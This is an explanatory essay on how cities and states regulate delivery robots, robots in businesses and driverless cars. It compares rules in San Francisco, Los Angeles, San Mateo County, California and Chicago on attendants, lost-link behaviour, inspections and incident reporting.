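| California, driverless road vehicles (2026) | Emergency officials get access to a manual override | Company describes how the vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition after a system failure | Safety driver in the first test phase only | Crashes, immobilisations and system failures | State can restrict, suspend or revoke |

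The rules give the least guidance on what robots should do when they lose communication. Washington, DC, is an exception because its law requires them to stop off the roadway. Cities that don't ask how their robots respond to a lost connection may not find out until the phone network fails.

### San Francisco's attendant

In 2017 a San Francisco supervisor, Norman Yee, proposed banning delivery robots from the city's sidewalks. The Board of Supervisors passed strict limits instead, according to AgriTechTomorrow's *San Francisco to robots* (2017). In early 2018, the resulting section of the city's Public Works Code, *Autonomous Delivery Devices on Sidewalks*, permitted only testing. Each company could have up to three robots, with a limit of nine citywide. The robots could operate only in industrial districts and travel at up to 3 miles an hour, slightly slower than the example robot.

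A human operator had to stay within 30 feet (about 9 metres) of the robot, a distance that takes three seconds to cover at a run of 3 metres per second. The operator would arrive too late to prevent most collisions, but could free a trapped person or drag the robot off a kerb ramp within seconds, even if the radio link had failed. This makes the lack of a rule on lost communication links less serious than it would be for an unattended robot.

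AgriTechTomorrow objected that hardly anyone lives in the permitted districts, so companies could not properly test deliveries to consumers. The restriction also limits what a trial can show about safety, because a robot that has operated for six months among warehouses has probably encountered few toddlers or wheelchair users.

A company that broke its permit conditions could lose its permit immediately and would then be barred from getting another. Companies had to report their own violations every month, so an honest report could end a company's business in the city. A milder first penalty might have produced better reports.

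### Los Angeles and the waiting robot

Los Angeles allows far more robots and does not require anyone to walk with them. The Los Angeles Department of Transportation's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules and Guidelines* (2021) allows a company to base 75 robots in each of three neighbourhoods, and sometimes more. A robot may weigh up to 100 pounds and travel at up to 5 miles an hour on the sidewalk.

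The city bars robots from waiting on kerb ramps, on crosswalks, on street corners or at bus stops, which protects the people whom a stopped robot would obstruct most. But it has no rule on lost communication, so a company can program its robots to stop wherever they are when the signal fails, and some will stop on a ramp. The company then has two hours from the city's notice to correct the problem, which is reasonable if the robot is beside a wall but too long if it has stranded a wheelchair user in the road.

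In an emergency, the city can order a company to "deactivate and remove" every robot in an area. Deactivating the robots first would leave them in the way of fire crews until someone collected them. It would be safer for robots that can still move to drive out of the area before they switch off.

### San Mateo County's permit for each robot

San Mateo County, south of San Francisco, regulates robots inside businesses. County supervisor Ray Mueller proposed the rules after discussing AI's effect on jobs and seeing the damage from battery fires (Cartwright, 2026, *County supervisor wants to regulate humanoid robots*). The county initially focused on humanoids. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, thought humanoids were at least ten years away from doing practical tasks, according to KQED's *San Mateo County Could Be First to Regulate Humanoid Robots*.

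The ordinance that took effect on 29 October 2026 covers much more than humanoids, so it matters even if Goldberg is right. According to a National Law Review summary, the source for the county's entries in the table, it applies to untethered, at least partly autonomous machines that mimic, replace or supplement human activity in businesses open to the public. It does not apply to fixed kiosks or machines that follow a fixed path. A self-driving floor cleaner in a supermarket would presumably be covered.

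A business needs a permit for each robot and each location, and must renew it every year. The application must include a plan for emergency manual shutdown, logs of incidents and malfunctions, and third-party safety audits. A trained supervisor must be on the premises whenever a robot works in an area open to customers.

"On the premises" is a looser requirement than San Francisco's 30 feet, because the supervisor could be in the kitchen. But distance may matter less than training. In the Cupertino restaurant, three employees stood next to the dancing humanoid and still could not stop it with a single action. San Mateo County's ordinance would not have applied there, because Cupertino is in another county. Even within San Mateo County, the ordinance covers only unincorporated areas, so a business may be able to avoid it by opening just inside a city's limits.

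If a business has reason to believe that a robot has harmed a person or an animal, it must stop using that robot immediately and report the incident within five business days. This order is sensible because nobody has to wait for an inspector before switching the robot off. But the duty to stop applies only to the robot involved, so if a software error caused the injury, identical robots with the same error can keep working, even at the same site.

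### California's rules for driverless vehicles

States decide whether driverless vehicles may operate on the road. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for them on 28 April 2026. A company must first test with a safety driver in the car, then test without one, and then apply to offer a commercial service. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), ordinary cars must complete 50,000 miles at each stage, and the company must also submit a safety case.

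Driving 50,000 miles is enough to expose common faults but not rare ones. Cruise estimated that the software error behind the San Francisco dragging would cause a similar collision at most once in 10 million miles, so the chance of one occurring within 50,000 miles is at most 0.5%. The argument about rare events therefore has to rest mostly on the safety case.

**Remote staff.** California requires remote assistants to have training and a driving licence, and to be able to immobilise the vehicle. The DMV told the state legislature that a foreign licence is valid, so Waymo can continue to employ assistants in the Philippines. The source is the California State Assembly's background paper for legislators, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

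**Response times.** Since July 2026, companies have had to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must know the vehicle's situation. Under this limit, San Francisco's dispatchers, who called Waymo 31 times during the December blackout, would have waited at most 15 and a half minutes in total for an answer. However, a company can meet the limit without moving the car.

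Local officials can issue emergency orders that close an area to driverless vehicles, and companies then have two minutes to direct their fleets out. If a company breaks such an order, its permit may be restricted or suspended. This is one of the few powers over driverless cars that the rules give to local officials rather than the state.

A company must file an immobilisation report when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to retrieve it or drive it away. The report includes how long the car stood there, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, whether it was on railway tracks and whether other cars from the same company stopped at the same time. These details help in recognising a common-cause failure.

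The definition leaves out cars that eventually drive on by themselves. Nearly all of Waymo's cars did so in the blackout, so only about 60 of the 1,593 recorded stops would have met the definition. A car that blocked an ambulance for half an hour and then drove on by itself would not appear in these reports.

### Getting permission back

Before April 2026, the California DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it rarely did either. The State Assembly counts two companies the DMV acted against, Pony.ai and Cruise.

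A safety check can itself cause a crash, as happened with a Pony.ai test car in October 2021. A diagnostic function wrongly flagged a tiny rounding difference as an error in the car's position. The driving system shut down, and the car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds. The DMV withdrew the company's permit and restored it the following year on condition that a safety driver sat in the car.

In August 2023, Cruise cars blocked emergency crews and one collided with a fire engine. The California DMV did not want to stop the whole service, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. Less than two months later, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. A smaller fleet makes such a collision less likely, but it does not correct the software.

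Under the new rules, the DMV can order a company to run fewer cars, cover a smaller area, operate for shorter hours or bring back safety drivers. The DMV should therefore act more quickly, because it no longer has to choose between a warning and closing a business. To have a restriction lifted, the company submits data on how it has corrected the problem. The DMV would learn more if it also required the company to recreate the failure and show that the car now responds safely.

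### What an inspector sees

A rule protects people only if someone can check whether a company follows it. An inspector may watch a live test, review a certificate from an outside body, or have only the company's own account to rely on.

Singapore relies partly on live tests. Its Land Transport Authority requires self-driving vehicles to pass an assessment on a closed circuit before they go on public roads. An assessor can put an obstacle in front of the vehicle and check whether it stops. The driverless shuttles in the Punggol district began their trials with a safety operator on board, which is a sensible precaution because the circuit cannot reproduce every street.

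Since November 2023, South Korea has allowed outdoor robots on sidewalks if they have passed a safety certification with 16 test items. Robots of up to 500 kg, ten times the weight of the example robot, can qualify. Because of the certificate, cities do not each have to test the same model, but it describes the robot as tested, before any later software updates.

Japan's requirements are lighter. Since April 2023, a company with small, remotely operated robots has only had to notify the prefectural authorities, not get a permit. The robots may not exceed 6 km/h and must have an emergency stop device. An official can test a stop button by pressing it, which is easier than verifying a claim about software.

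American cities rely mostly on what companies tell them. Los Angeles requires a company to show officials a demonstration vehicle before approval, but the Los Angeles Department of Transportation does not specify that the vehicle must move or show that it can stop. San Francisco reserved the right to watch at least one test session. An uneventful session reveals little about how a robot responds to faults, unless the inspector asks someone to cut the radio link.

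San Mateo County's third-party audits are better evidence than a company's own description, although their value depends on who chooses the auditor and what the auditor tests. An inspector could test whether a written shutdown plan works by arriving unannounced, picking an employee and asking them to stop the robot. The plan fails this test if the employee has to start by looking for a phone app.

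California also relies on companies to report their driverless cars' traffic violations to the DMV. When a driverless car breaks a traffic law, a police officer can leave a "notice of noncompliance" with the car's registration papers. The company then has 72 hours to send the notice to the DMV, or 24 if the officer saw a clear danger of injury. The police don't have to send a copy, according to the California State Assembly, so the DMV may never learn of a notice that the company loses. The rules set no penalty for the violation itself.

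A city without robotics engineers could still check basic safety functions in half an hour. An official could pick one robot from the fleet, have it drive towards a padded dummy, switch off its radio link halfway along a block, and press its stop button if it has one. The official could measure the results with a stopwatch and a tape measure and compare them with the figures in the application. These tests would expose a company whose robots do not behave as described, though one trial of each kind would not prove reliability.

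### What Chicago did after two collisions

Chicago relies on robot companies to investigate themselves. On 22 March 2026, a Serve Robotics delivery robot drove through the glass wall of a bus shelter, and two days later a Coco robot did the same at another shelter. Nobody was hurt.

GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), a newspaper article republished by the robotics laboratory of the University of Pennsylvania, reports that the companies gave different explanations. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said that three sensors had failed at the same moment and that the glass was hard to see in the robot's video. He described the sensors as layers of protection, each of which should catch what another misses. If clear glass defeated all three, this was a common-cause failure, meaning the sensors were not independent. A Penn researcher is working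 on an ultrasonic sensor to detect glass, because sound does not pass through it as light does.

In Coco's case, a remote operator decided to steer around a post by going through the shelter. Dull light made the glass difficult to detect, and the operator saw the same poor image that the software had.

The city's response was mild. Its transport and business departments contacted both companies and confirmed that they were responsible for the repair costs, according to Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*. Mayor Brandon Johnson said the pilot programme was "serving its purpose" by showing what needed to improve. IBTimes Singapore's *Counting the Collisions* reported that his office had announced neither a suspension nor a formal assessment. That article is a weak source, but its account is consistent with the fact that Coco's robots were still working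 at the end of August. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reports that a "deployment error" then sent several of them onto the same stretch of sidewalk.

The known changes came from the companies. Serve reprogrammed its robots to slow down near bus shelters, and Coco told its operators never to drive through one. Both measures are sensible, but they cover only bus shelters, so a robot could still fail to see a glass door or a shop window. A city order could have required both companies to show that their robots stop for a sheet of clean glass.

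Alderman Daniel La Spata refused to let the companies expand in his ward after most residents in a survey opposed it. His colleague Walter Burnett told CBS News' *Delivery robot goes viral after crashing into West Town bus shelter* that he would consider the companies' compliance with safety protocols before deciding whether the robots could stay after the pilot. The pilot ends in May 2027 unless the City Council acts, which gives the city a chance to demand better evidence.

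The city's evidence is hard to interpret. City departments review monthly reports from Coco and Serve, according to WBEZ. For 2025, the companies reported only a handful of safety incidents in nearly 30,000 miles. Josh Robertson, who started a petition against the robots, says he has received hundreds of reports. His figure probably includes minor complaints and comes from people who already object to the robots. The companies, in turn, have reason to leave out doubtful incidents.

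A man told the Chicago Tribune that he had tripped over a Serve robot and needed stitches and a tetanus shot. But Serve said that he "simply walked away" without visible marks, though it later processed a claim for him. Since December 2025, residents have been able to report problems through the city's 311 service line, so officials can compare complaints with the companies' reports.

### Should someone have to stand nearby?

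The strongest safety argument for an on-site supervisor is that a person beside the robot can act after something has gone wrong, even without a radio link. They can press the stop button, free a trapped scarf or push the robot off a railway track. In Miami, an attendant would have had about 15 minutes to drag the stranded robot clear or call the railway. In Chicago, someone walking next to the Coco robot would probably have noticed the glass.

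Attendants are less useful for preventing sudden collisions, because their attention fades and their reactions are slow, just like those of remote staff.

Supporters also want to protect jobs. In *Chicago leaders speak out after delivery robots cause damage* (Jordan, 2026), Chicago resident Melissa Bers says the robots take work away from people. Requiring a worker beside every robot keeps one job per machine, but it is a poor way to help couriers, who lose the delivery work and may not get the supervising jobs.

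Fleet companies can reply that an attendant removes the reason for having a robot. If an attendant costs $25 an hour and the robot makes two deliveries in that time, the attendant adds $12.50 to each delivery and could carry the food instead. A remote assistant who earns the same and looks after 20 robots adds about 63 cents per delivery.

This objection is much weaker inside a restaurant or shop, where employees are present anyway. San Mateo County requires one trained supervisor on the premises, not one for each robot, so for most businesses the main cost is training. The requirement would be a heavy burden for a shop without staff, but such a shop also has nobody to help a customer if a robot knocks them over.

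San Mateo County also deals with job losses separately from safety. A business whose robot displaces workers can move them to equivalent jobs for at least six months, give them 60 days' notice and four weeks' pay, or pay a county fee that supports people looking for new work. This is better than using a safety rule to protect jobs, because each measure can then be judged by whether it achieves its own purpose.

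For small delivery robots, a limit on rescue time could provide much of the protection at a fraction of the cost. On a grid of streets, a worker cycling at 15 km/h from the centre of an area of about 12.5 square kilometres can reach any point in it within ten minutes. If 75 robots work there, the worker adds about 17 cents to the cost of each delivery. This arrangement fails when many robots stop at once, because one cyclist can rescue only one at a time. Even ten minutes may be too long if a robot stops on a railway.

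A fair rule would depend on what the machine can do to someone before help arrives. A humanoid that can fall on a customer, or a sweeper that can drag a pedestrian, should have a trained person close by. A 50 kg delivery robot should have an attendant during its first weeks in a new district, as driverless cars in California begin with a safety driver. After that, remote staff and a rescue limit should be enough if the records from those weeks are good. San Francisco's ordinance had no second stage, so a company had to keep using attendants however well its robots performed.

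### City rules or state rules?

City officials know their own streets, including which ramp leads to a clinic and which sidewalk fills up after a football match. San Francisco's experience with driverless taxis supports this argument. In January 2023, the county transportation authority asked the state to reject Waymo's plan to serve the whole city, and described cars that had blocked traffic for minutes to hours. The state approved a large expansion for Cruise in August. Disruptive incidents followed within days and led Cruise to halve its fleet.

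Some objections to robots are political rather than technical. In November 2026, a Vancouver councillor asked the city to abandon its planned trial of delivery robots, citing the privatisation of public space, barriers to access and the effect on local jobs, in a motion titled *Restoring Vancouver's Leadership as an Inclusive, Compassionate and Resilient City* (Maloney, 2026). Better brakes would not address any of these objections, but elected councillors can weigh them against cheaper deliveries, and residents can vote out councillors whose decisions they oppose.

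One argument for uniform rules is that they would lower companies' costs. A company that works in 50 cities may need to file 50 applications, and Los Angeles charges $10,000 a year for up to 50 robots. Different speed limits are easy to program, but different requirements for stop buttons, signs or warning sounds can require different hardware. Large companies can absorb these costs more easily than small ones, so differing rules may also reduce competition.

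Uniform rules can be safer too. Few cities employ anyone who can assess a watchdog timer, and neither of the two city schemes in the table requires a particular response to a lost link. A state or national body could hire one team of engineers to do this work for every city. It would also receive incident reports from all of them, so it could recognize a pattern if the same fault caused one collision each in Chicago, Miami and Los Angeles.

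But a uniform rule can be too lax everywhere it applies. A 2020 Pennsylvania law allows delivery robots weighing up to 550 pounds without cargo to travel at 12 miles an hour on sidewalks. At those limits, a robot has about 3,600 joules of kinetic energy, about 32 times as much as one at the Los Angeles limits. A national authority can also overreact. China's pause on permits after the Wuhan outage affected companies whose cars had not failed.

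The two sides are partly arguing about different matters, so it makes sense to divide the rules between levels of government. A state or national authority should set the rules for stop functions, responses to a lost link and the format of incident reports, because these depend on the machine. The city should decide fleet sizes, waiting places, hours and temporary closures, which depend on the street. California has moved slightly in this direction with self-driving cars, since the state issues the permits and local officials can order cars out of an emergency zone.

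This division would not end the conflict, because a city can use its power over where robots operate to ban them in practice. Allowing only nine robots, and only in industrial districts, comes close to a ban. A state could require a city to publish its reasons for such limits and review them after a year. A city that does not want delivery robots should say so and vote on it, rather than write safety conditions that no company can meet.
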